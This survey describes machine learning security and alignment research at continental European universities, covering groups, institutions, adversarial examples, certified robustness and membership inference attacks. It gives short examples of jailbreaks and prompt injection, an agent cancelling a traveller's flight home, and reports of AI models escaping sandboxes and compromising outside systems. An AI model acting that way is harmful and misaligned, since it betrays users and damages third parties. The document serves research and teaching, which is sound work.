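# Machine learning security and alignment research at universities in continental Europe

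## The groups, the institutions behind them and the problems they study

Machine learning security is the study of how attackers can make machine learning systems fail and how much those systems reveal about their training data. Alignment research has the broader aim of building AI systems that pursue what their developers and users intend, whether or not an attacker is present. In continental Europe, universities and public research institutes do most of this work, largely with public funding. The best-known groups are in Zurich, Lausanne, Tübingen and Saarbrücken, and others work in the Netherlands, Belgium, Italy and elsewhere in Germany.

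In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), after several organisations had disclosed that their AI models had escaped from sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and compromised outsiders' systems. The signatories write that these incidents can be read as evidence that alignment matters, or as an irresponsible lapse in ordinary security practice that stronger sandboxes would have prevented. They want more work on both alignment and security, and in the meantime they want developers to keep models with hacking skills off the internet by default. The signatories include Battista Biggio and Ambra Demontis of the University of Cagliari, Tijl De Bie of Ghent University, Matthew Blaschko of KU Leuven, and Rebekka Burkholz and Thorsten Eisenhofer of CISPA, the German research centre for information security.

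### The problems

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a forger might add a few faint specks to a cheque, which a human clerk would overlook, so that a banking app reads 100 as 700 from a photograph of it. A coffee stain may also confuse the app, but it isn't an adversarial example because nobody intended the error. Adding more photographs of stained cheques to the training data will probably help with stains, but it helps much less against a forger, who searches for whatever the app still gets wrong.

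The risk to the bank depends on whether the forger can try thousands of specks on a private copy of the app or must use a real cheque for each attempt, and on whether the specks can go anywhere or only in the margin. Because calling a system secure means little without such details, security researchers set them out beforehand in a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what counts as success.

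An attacker can also target a model before it is trained, by planting examples in the training data to change how the model will behave. This is called data poisoning. For example, if an email provider trains its spam filter on messages that users mark as "not spam", a spammer can open an account and mark his own advertisements that way.

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. This can reveal private information even if the model never outputs the record. For example, if a clinic trained a model only on patients with an addiction, anyone who can establish that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour has an addiction, which the clinic had a duty to keep secret.

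Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them to decline certain requests, which is called safety training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what this training should make it refuse. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for a threatening letter to a former partner, get a refusal, and reword the request until the chatbot writes the letter.

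In a prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions placed in material it reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is the victim. For example, a woman asks her assistant to summarise the morning's messages, one of them contains an instruction to send the rest of her inbox to a stranger, and the assistant does so. The danger grows with AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, email or code execution. A chatbot without tools could have written her a bad summary, but it could not have sent her inbox to anyone.

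Some failures need no attacker at all. A traveller tells an agent to bring the cost of a holiday under 800 euros, and the agent cancels the flight home. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and it is hard partly because an instruction captures the intention only in part. (European policy documents more often speak of trustworthy AI, a broader term that also takes in lawfulness, privacy, human oversight and transparency.)

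Interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour from its inputs, its internal activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs) or its internal computations. To explain from the inputs why a bank's model rejected a loan application, a researcher can change the applicant's postcode and see whether the decision changes. The researcher can also trace where the network stores the postcode and how it uses that information, which takes far more work but gives a better idea of how the model will treat future applicants.

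Much of what these groups publish consists of attacks on machine learning systems. The Secure and Private AI (SPY) Lab at ETH Zurich says it designs attacks that probe a system's worst-case performance in order to understand the system and eventually improve its safety. A model's average score shows how it performs with ordinary users, but not how it performs against an attacker.

### The institutions

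Switzerland has two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, while the cantons run its other traditional universities. The federal institutes work much like other universities but focus strongly on science and engineering. Their professors run their own labs, teach and supervise doctoral students. Swissinfo's *Swiss universities seek to stem tech espionage after Iranian scandal* reports that ETH Zurich screens applicants from sanctioned or high-risk countries, and that applications in fields such as AI already faced scrutiny. ETH Zurich had reviewed about 1,250 applications under its revised procedure and rejected more than 80 applicants, while EPFL had turned down 48. These figures cover all subjects, so the effect on machine learning groups is unclear.

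Several kinds of institution do this research in Germany. The universities, including the technical universities of Berlin, Munich and Darmstadt, belong to the federal states, and they teach and award degrees. The Max Planck Society runs institutes for basic research that have no ordinary undergraduate teaching, and their doctoral students get their degrees from a partner university. The most relevant here is the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which has sites in Tübingen and Stuttgart.

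The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security is the eighteenth centre of the Helmholtz Association, which runs large national research centres with long-term programmes. It is based in Saarbrücken and neighbouring St. Ingbert, close to France and Luxembourg, and describes itself as a "national Big Science institution" (CISPA, 2026). Its remit is all of information security, including cryptography, machine learning and the way people handle passwords.

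ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of machine learning researchers and sites. A researcher can be a member while working for a university anywhere in Europe. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen is a research institute in one town, with its own principal investigators, who each lead a group there. The two are sometimes confused because they share a name, and Maksym Andriushchenko's career illustrates the difference.

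Andriushchenko took his doctorate at EPFL in 2024 under Nicolas Flammarion and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher, when he was already an ELLIS member. The Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen* gives 1 September 2025 as his start date as a principal investigator at the institute. The appointment also made him an independent research group leader at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and at the Tübingen AI Center, a joint venture of that institute and the University of Tübingen. He leads one group across the three institutions, and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment* page lists four doctoral students in it. A paper from the group can carry all three institutional names, and anyone who ranks European institutions by counting papers will then count it three times.

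Sahar Abdelnabi's appointment, from 1 October 2025, has the same three parts. She came from Microsoft Research in Cambridge and had done her doctorate at CISPA. The Tübingen AI Center announced a third principal investigator with them, Maximilian Dax, who applies machine learning to scientific data such as gravitational waves. Two of that autumn's three recruits work on safety, but the ELLIS Institute is not a safety institute.

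Some researchers also connect institutions in different cities. Michael Backes, the founding director of CISPA, received an affiliated professorship at the Technical University of Munich in 2025 (CISPA, 2025). Martin Vechev is a full professor at ETH Zurich and a founder of INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, where he grew up.

### The groups in late 2026

Researchers change posts often, and web pages are slow to reflect this. The biography on Andriushchenko's group page in Tübingen, for example, still describes him as a postdoctoral researcher at EPFL. The last column therefore gives a recent year in which each person held the post.

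| Group or place | Leading researchers | Main problem | Held the post in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPY Lab, ETH Zurich | Florian Tramèr | How language models behave at their worst: what they leak and how they fail under attack | 2026 |
| SRI Lab, ETH Zurich | Martin Vechev | Proofs that small changes to an input cannot alter a model's answer; tests of language models | 2026 |
| Theory of Machine Learning lab, EPFL | Nicolas Flammarion | Why training produces the models it does; robustness and jailbreaks | 2025 |
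| NLP lab, EPFL | Antoine Bosselut | How language models represent knowledge and reason | 2025 |
| AI Safety and Alignment, Tübingen | Maksym Andriushchenko | Alignment and evaluation of AI agents | 2025 |
| COMPASS, Tübingen | Sahar Abdelnabi | Secure and steerable agents, including several agents that cooperate | 2025 |
| University of Tübingen | Matthias Bethge, Matthias Hein | Machine vision that holds up under changed or hostile inputs | 2025 |
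| CISPA, Saarbrücken | Michael Backes, Yang Zhang, Mario Fritz | Privacy and security of machine learning models | 2026 |
| SprintML Lab, CISPA | Franziska Boenisch, Adam Dziedzic | Privacy for the people whose data trains a model | 2026 |
| CISPA, Saarbrücken | Lea Schönherr | Attacks on speech and language models | 2026 |
| University of Amsterdam | Jelle Zuidema | Interpretability of language and speech models | 2025 |
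| University of Groningen | Arianna Bisazza | Interpretability of language models, across many languages | 2025 |
| Tilburg University | Grzegorz Chrupała, Afra Alishahi | What speech and language models represent internally | 2025 |
| KU Leuven | Matthew Blaschko | Whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right | 2026 |
| Ghent University | Tijl De Bie | Fairness, and the political leanings of language models | 2026 |
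| University of Cagliari | Battista Biggio | Adversarial examples and data poisoning | 2026 |
| TU Berlin | Klaus-Robert Müller, Konrad Rieck | Explaining a model's decisions (Müller); machine learning in computer security (Rieck) | 2025 |
| TU Munich | Stephan Günnemann | Robustness, including that of models that work on networks of linked data | 2025 |
| TU Darmstadt | Iryna Gurevych, Kristian Kersting | Language processing (Gurevych); models that combine learning with explicit reasoning (Kersting) | 2025 |
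| University of Stuttgart | Thilo Hagendorff | Deceptive and unsafe behaviour in language models | 2025 |

A one-line summary of each group leaves out a lot, especially for CISPA, which contains many groups. CISPA's *Organigramm* (2026), a staff chart dated 1 August, lists 49 faculty members in six research areas. Trustworthy Information Processing has the most, with 14, including Backes, Fritz, Zhang, Boenisch and Dziedzic. Schönherr and Eisenhofer work in Threat Detection and Defenses, alongside researchers who look for bugs in ordinary software. The chart also shows hubs in Berlin and Munich, and the Munich hub has no head yet.

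Working alongside specialists in encryption and web security influences how CISPA's researchers approach AI. They treat a machine learning model much as those colleagues treat any other system that handles sensitive data. Boenisch, who joined the faculty in September 2023, studies privacy from the perspective of individual users and data owners, according to CISPA (2025). Fritz describes his group's aim more broadly on CISPA's website, saying that it wants to advance the state of the art and have intelligent systems comply with "our expectations on security, privacy, and safety".

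The Tübingen groups that started in 2025 describe their work differently. Andriushchenko's group lists the alignment of autonomous agents first among its interests, then rigorous evaluation, then how models generalise to situations their training data did not cover. It also wants to inform the public about what the most advanced models can do. COMPASS falls somewhere between this approach and the CISPA tradition. Its stated aim is safe, aligned and interpretable agents, with an emphasis on security. Abdelnabi worked on security before COMPASS, and the Tübingen AI Center credits one of her papers with first identifying indirect prompt injection, in which the attack reaches a model through material it processes.

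Two labs in the same department at ETH Zurich take opposite approaches to the subject. Tramèr's lab mostly looks for failures. He trained in computer security and cryptography, earned a doctorate from Stanford and spent a year at Google Brain, which was then one of Google's AI research groups. In *Florian Tramer*, a short profile published by the Foresight Institute, he says he currently studies the worst-case behaviour of large language models from an adversary's point of view, to reduce long-term threats to users' safety and privacy.

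Vechev's Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab grew out of research on programming languages, where researchers commonly aim to prove that a program can never do a certain thing. The early entries in the lab's news list concern tools that check conventional software. In 2018 the lab extended this aim to neural networks with a paper on certifying the safety and robustness of deep learning and the release of ERAN, a tool that analyses the robustness of neural networks. By 2024 the lab was also publishing on language models that contradict themselves and on ways to steal watermarks, the hidden statistical marks that identify a text as machine-written.

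Its main focus may have shifted again since. Most of the 2026 papers that INSAIT's *Prof. Martin Vechev* lists are about mathematics, specifically how good language models' proofs are and whether a model will go along with a false theorem because the user seems to believe it. In 2025, Vechev still had papers at machine learning venues on certified training, a way of training a network that makes its robustness easier to prove.

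## Testing and proving that image classifiers resist small changes

Much of the security research at Cagliari, Tübingen, EPFL and ETH Zurich grew out of the narrow question of whether a model still gives the right answer when someone changes its input slightly. Researchers mostly study this on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Images are easy to change by tiny amounts, and people seldom disagree about what they show.

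### The Cagliari group's early attacks

Papers on adversarial examples often date the subject to 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too faint to see could fool deep neural networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date it to 2004. By then, other researchers had shown that a spammer could mislead a simple filter by changing a few words while keeping the message readable. Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli's group at the University of Cagliari, in Sardinia, came to the subject through work on spam and malware.

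The group's best-known early work on data poisoning is *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012), a joint paper with researchers in Tübingen. The researchers used 100 images to train a support vector machine, a simple classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. They then added one image with a false label and adjusted its pixels to raise the error rate as much as possible. In the runs they show, the error rate rose from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than a false label alone caused. The attacker knew the entire training set, which is unrealistic, and with so few images the results varied a lot from run to run.

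The group then turned to attacks on a finished model. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that went online later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. These detectors count how often certain structural keywords occur in a file. Deleting keywords tends to break a PDF, so the researchers allowed their attacker only to add them. With each detector set to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files, a linear support vector machine missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker could not see inside the detector and had to rely on an imitation trained on 100 files.

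Neural networks seemed much safer at first, but only because the attack searched poorly. It followed the slope of the detector's score downhill, and a neural network's score was often flat, so the search stalled almost immediately. When the researchers also steered the search towards files that resembled harmless ones, the attack got past the neural networks too. Over the following decade, researchers repeatedly made the same mistake of judging a model safe because a weak attack had failed.

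### The attacker's problem

Research on images settled on a standard version of what the attacker is trying to do. Take an image x whose correct class is y, a model f, and a loss L, which is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a changed image z that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(z), y), subject to ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

The condition on the right, which is part of the threat model, keeps z within a distance ε (epsilon) of the original image. The images that satisfy it form a norm ball of radius ε. The most common way to measure the distance is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Benchmarks usually set ε at 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance and lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot if the rest stay nearly the same.

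Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the model and can therefore compute the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel affects the loss. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back into the ball if it has left.

The defender wants high robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly whatever allowed change the attacker makes. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Proofs provide a lower bound, while attacks provide only an upper bound, since a better attack might fool the model on more images. A defence that survives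 a weak attack could therefore still have a robust accuracy of zero.

### Why so many defences failed

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), they report that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which deprive the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

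The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes several ways a defence can keep an attacker from getting a useful gradient. Some defences include a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values. Others change the image or the network at random, so the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it. Others pass the image through a network many times, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. An attacker who knows how the defence works can usually get around it, for example by averaging over the randomness.

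Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed against the particular defence being tested. This helped less than one might expect. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took thirteen recent defences from the main conferences, all of which had come with some attempt at an adaptive evaluation, and got past every one. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. They concluded that people cannot automate adaptive attacks and must tune each one by hand. (Florian Tramèr was then at Stanford, and Wieland Brendel, another of the four authors, was in Tübingen.)

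Researchers had begun to test defences for obfuscated gradients by checking for five warning signs, and a defence that showed none of them passed. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) from ETH Zurich and KU Leuven studied defences that add random noise and found that the signs miss some cases.

One defence, adversarial training, held up fairly well throughout. Developers attack the model while they train it and teach it the right answer for each altered image. This takes a lot of computation because each training step includes an attack.

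### AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein at the University of Tübingen wanted a test that anyone could run on a new defence without tuning. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) begins with two reasons why PGD fails.

PGD takes steps of a fixed length, and a poor choice of length can leave the search stuck. Auto-PGD starts with long steps that explore the whole range of allowed changes. At set checkpoints it tests whether the loss is still rising often enough, and if not, it halves the step and returns to the best image so far. The user only has to choose the number of steps.

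The other reason is the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, becomes almost flat when a model is very confident. Suppose a developer multiplies all of a model's class scores by 1,000. The model's answers stay exactly the same, but the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a loss that ignores such scaling:

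DLR = −(score of the correct class − best score among the other classes) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The new loss is a fraction, so multiplying every score by 1,000 scales its top and bottom equally and leaves the loss unchanged. On one defended model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Auto-PGD left a robust accuracy of 79.67% with cross-entropy and 41.16% with the new loss.

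AutoAttack runs both versions of Auto-PGD along with two existing attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the model's prediction. Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko helped develop, searches at random without using gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by hiding the gradient. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, and the settings are the same for every model.

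Croce and Hein ran this on 49 models from recent conference papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, and one for handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues' original adversarial training fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, and several newer defences that had been reported as better were actually worse. Croce and Hein also tested nine models with random components, and all nine had lower robust accuracy than reported.

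Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test, so these results don't contradict Tramèr and colleagues. Martin Vechev's SRI Lab at ETH Zurich tried to automate some of the work of adapting attacks to each defence. Its researchers broke existing adaptive attacks into reusable components and used a program to search for the combination that works best against a given defence. They tested it on 24 defences in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). On ten of them, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, so a fixed test can still greatly overstate how robust a defence is. On the other 14, the program did about as well as AutoAttack or better.

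### The public ranking

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to published models and ranks them. Croce and Hein built it with Andriushchenko, Edoardo Debenedetti and Nicolas Flammarion, all then at EPFL, and colleagues at Princeton. They run the test themselves rather than rely on figures from a defence's developers.

Croce and colleagues also exclude three kinds of model because no standard test for them is reliable yet: models whose gradient is zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem every time they classify an image. They accept the risk of excluding a good defence so that people can trust the figures. AutoAttack also flags its own result when it looks doubtful, and a separate column records the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found with any attack.

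That column affects the ranking even among the top entries. The MeanSparse entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack cut its score to 73.10%, and it now ranks second. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended models for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The leader, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, classified 93.68% of ordinary images correctly and 73.71% under attack. An undefended model on the list classified 94.78% of ordinary images correctly and none under attack. Four published defences scored below 2% under attack, including ones from ICCV 2019 and ICLR 2020 papers.

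Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose quickly for a while, from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' 2018 model to 66.56% for the best model of March 2021. The current leader and the newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024. The ranking remains a standard benchmark, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) tests the 2024 leader. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best robust accuracy is only 42.66%.

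Robust models also do worse than undefended ones on ordinary images, but papers tend to leave out the undefended model, which hides the difference. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models' accuracy was lower by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points, and the CIFAR-10 figure hardly changes.

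### Proving that no small change works

Even if the best known attack fails, a better one might succeed. Certified robustness means having a mathematical proof that no allowed change to an input alters the model's answer. The SRI Lab pursued such proofs using abstract interpretation, a technique from programming language research that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s to check ordinary software. The analyser runs a program on a description of a whole set of inputs at once. The description must cover every value that can occur, but may include some that can't.

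*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied abstract interpretation to neural networks. The method represents the whole norm ball around an image and computes how each layer of the network transforms that representation. If every output in the final representation gives the right class, the model classifies every image in the ball correctly.

A tiny network shows how this works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units that use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

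- a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- s = a − b + 1

A positive s means "seven" and a negative s means "one". When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, we get a = 3, b = 1 and s = 3, so the answer is "seven". An attacker who can change each input by up to 1 can set x₁ anywhere from 1 to 3 and x₂ anywhere from 0 to 2.

The simplest description is an interval for each number. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 5, and so does a. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 3, so b lies between 0 and 3. The lowest possible s is then 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, and the highest is 5 − 0 + 1 = 6. Because this range includes negative numbers, these intervals can't rule out the answer "one".

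In fact s never drops below 1. The attacker would have to set x₁ to 1 to get a down to 1, and to 3 to get b up to 3. He can't do both, but the intervals for a and b no longer show that both depend on x₁. In a deep network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further, until the bounds are useless.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced DeepPoly, which keeps some of this information. For each unit it stores an upper and a lower limit written as a linear formula in the earlier units. In the example x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so a equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. For b, DeepPoly uses the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, which gives b ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.75. Putting both into the formula for s gives:

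s ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.75 + 1 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 0.25

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it equals 0.5. That is above zero, so the answer is "seven" everywhere in the ball.

| Method | Lowest s when inputs move by up to 1 | Radius up to which "seven" is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −1 | 0.75 |
| DeepPoly's linear bounds | 0.5 | about 1.17 |
| The network's true behaviour | 1 | 1.5 |

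The tighter bounds take more computing because the analyser has to trace each unit's formula back through the earlier layers. Exact methods don't scale to large networks. The linear formulas are also useful beyond the norm ball, and Singh and colleagues used them to certify some networks against image rotations.

Bounds on an ordinary network are usually too loose to prove anything at realistic sizes of ε. Certified training keeps them tight but lowers accuracy a lot. RobustBench lists one such model for CIFAR-10, a five-layer network that classifies 44.73% of ordinary images correctly and is proven robust on 32.24% of the test images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those last two figures. The leading model is more than twice as accurate, both on ordinary images and under AutoAttack, but has no proof of robustness.

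That entry dates from 2020, and certified training has improved since. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2023), from the SRI Lab, reported about 52% ordinary accuracy and 35% proven robust accuracy. This is still a long way behind adversarial training. The gap is much smaller on easy tasks. Among the models for handwritten digits that Croce and Hein attacked, the most robust was one trained to be provably robust. Its proven robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%.

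Randomised smoothing scales better. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that it stays the same for any change to the image within a certain radius. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the radius is typically smaller than changes people would fail to notice, and classifying all the copies takes a lot of computing.

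A proof also covers only the size and type of change chosen for it. Croce and colleagues call robustness to these small changes necessary but not sufficient. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a certificate for changes of up to ε = 8/255 per pixel does not cover it.

### Failures without an attacker

A model can also fail because the photograph is blurred or the setting is unfamiliar. RobustBench ranks models separately on common corruptions of this kind, using average accuracy because no attacker is choosing the worst case.

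A group in Tübingen that included Matthias Bethge and Brendel found that such failures happen partly because standard networks rely more on texture than on shape. *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased towards Texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) tested people and networks on images whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, and a standard network, ResNet-50, chose it about 22% of the time. The group then trained the same network on pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped. Its share of shape choices rose to about 81%, and it coped better with many kinds of noise and distortion that it had not been trained on.

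Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) later described this as a case of shortcut learning, in which a model picks up a rule that works on the usual tests and fails elsewhere. For example, a network may recognise cows by the grass they stand on and then miss a cow on a beach. A test set drawn from the same collection of photographs as the training set will not reveal this, because its cows stand on grass too.

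Shortcuts may also help explain adversarial examples, since an attacker can change the fine surface patterns that a model relies on. But teaching a network to use shape instead doesn't solve both problems, because an attacker who searches the allowed small changes can still fool it.

### What carried over to language models

The testing habits carried over best to research on language models. Researchers who attack these models also state a threat model and adapt their attacks to each defence, and several of them have tested image classifiers too. In slides from September 2025, Andriushchenko lists RobustBench with later benchmarks for jailbreaks and for the harmful use of AI agents. Attacks on chatbots have also used random search, the method behind Square Attack.

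The norm ball did not carry over to language models. A word can't be changed by 3% the way a pixel can, and two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing, so it is hard to say which inputs a language model should treat alike. Attacks are also harder to judge, because an image classifier only has to give the wrong label for an attack to succeed, while someone has to read a chatbot's answer and decide whether it is harmful.

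A proof of robustness requires an agreed set of allowed changes. Andriushchenko notes that guarantees are possible for norm-bounded adversarial examples, but lists the form of a meaningful guarantee for a language model as an open question.

Language models that accept images can also be fooled by small changes to a picture, even if the attacker leaves the text alone. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* finds no defence for such deployed systems that is at once scalable, provable and robust in practice.

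## CISPA: finding out whose data trained a model

Researchers at CISPA are better known for attacks that use a model's answers to find out whose data trained it than for attacks that alter images to change those answers. CISPA began in 2011 as the Center for IT-Security, Privacy and Accountability, and several of its privacy researchers studied leaks from medical studies before they turned to neural networks.

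Medical researchers often publish averages from a study and keep each participant's measurements private. Someone who has a person's measurements may be able to tell from the averages whether that person took part, which can reveal a diagnosis. Michael Backes, Pascal Berrang, Mathias Humbert and Praveen Manoharan examined this risk for microRNAs, which are short RNA molecules, in *Membership Privacy in MicroRNA-based Studies* (2016). Hagestedt, Humbert and colleagues did the same for databases of chemical marks on DNA in *Membership Inference Against DNA Methylation Databases*.

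A machine learning model is a similar summary. Its developer computes it from many people's records and lets outsiders use it without showing them the records. Backes, Berrang and Humbert studied the same question for machine learning models in *ML-Leaks*, with Ahmed Salem, Yang Zhang and Mario Fritz.

CISPA's groups now attack models in many other ways. Zhang's CISPA course, *Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, also covers reconstructing training data, stealing a model and getting it to produce toxic text. Fritz co-wrote Sahar Abdelnabi's paper on indirect prompt injection.

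### Shadow models

A model is often more confident about records from its training data than about new ones. An attacker can learn little from this alone, because he can't know how confident the model would have been if it hadn't been trained on a given record. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) got around this by training their own models.

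The attacker first collects records similar to the ones that trained the target. He uses some of them to train a shadow model, which imitates the target, and sets the rest aside. He then runs all the records through the shadow model. Since he knows which ones it was trained on, he can use its outputs to train another model, the attack model, to tell whether a record was in the training data. To test a record, he gives it to the target and runs the target's output through the attack model.

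Shokri and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell if a record had been used to train a model just by sending queries to the finished model. The attack was right about 94% of the time on models that Google's commercial service had built from 10,000 retail records, and 74% of the time on Amazon's. Guessing would be right half the time. For hospital records from Texas, the attack was right more than 70% of the time.

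An earlier method trained several shadow models and one attack model for each class. *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which appeared at a security conference in 2019, showed that an attacker needs far fewer models. On CIFAR-100, the earlier method used 10 shadow models and 100 attack models. Its precision, the share of records it identified as training data that really were, was 0.95, and its recall, the share of training records it found, was 0.94. With one model of each kind, Salem and colleagues reached 0.95 on both.

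They then dropped the assumption that the attacker has similar data. Using a shadow model trained on newsgroup posts, they attacked the CIFAR-100 classifier with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93. The shadow model no longer imitated the target, but the attack model could still learn from it how a model's answers differ between records it was trained on and records it wasn't. In the simplest version, the attacker trains no models and only checks whether the target's highest probability is above a threshold.

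These models were easy to attack, however. The CIFAR-100 classifier had largely memorized its training images and labelled only 22% of new images correctly. Dropout, a standard way to reduce such overfitting by randomly removing connections during training, cut the attack's precision to 0.61 and its recall to 0.60, while the classifier's accuracy fell by just one percentage point.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

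As models improved, researchers needed a better attack. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which became the standard test after the paper appeared at a conference in 2022. All six researchers, including Florian Tramèr, worked at Google, and one was also at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

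Some records are harder to learn than others. A model may be confident about an ordinary record that it has never seen and unsure about an odd one that it has. LiRA therefore compares the model's answer with what one would expect for that particular record. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without it. For each one, he takes the probability p that it gives to the correct answer and converts it into a score:

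s = log(p / (1 − p))

These scores roughly follow a bell curve, so a mean μ and a variance σ² are enough to describe each half. The attacker then computes the score s of the target model and divides the height of one curve at that point by the height of the other:

Λ = N(s | μ_in, σ²_in) / N(s | μ_out, σ²_out)

Here N is the height of the bell curve, "in" refers to the shadow models trained with the record, and "out" to those trained without it. If Λ is far above 1, the record was probably in the training data.

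Suppose a clinic's model predicts whether a drug will help a patient. The drug helped one woman, although it rarely helps people like her. Shadow models trained without her record give her an average score of 0, or a probability of 50%. Those trained with it average 3, or about 95%. The standard deviation is 1 in both cases. The clinic's own model gives her 95%, so s = 2.94. At that point the "in" curve has a height of 0.398 and the "out" curve 0.0052, so Λ is about 76 and she was very probably a patient.

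The drug usually helps men like the next patient, and shadow models predict this whether or not they were trained on his record. His average score is 3 with the record and 2.8 without it. The clinic's model gives him 95% too, but his Λ is about 1.01, so the attacker learns almost nothing about whether his record was in the training data. An attack based only on the model's confidence would treat the two patients alike.

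### Why average accuracy misleads

Earlier papers mostly reported an attack's average accuracy. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem with this measure using two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a privacy concern.

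The same thing happened with a real attack, which labels a record as training data if the model's loss on it is low. It was right about 60% of the time on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most accurate, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was right every time. So it could reliably identify images that were not in the training data, but not images that were.

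Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate, the share of members that the attack finds, at a very low false-positive rate, the share of non-members wrongly called members. They compared their attack, LiRA, with earlier attacks on models that had not overfitted badly, including an attack by Long and colleagues that guesses only about unusual records.

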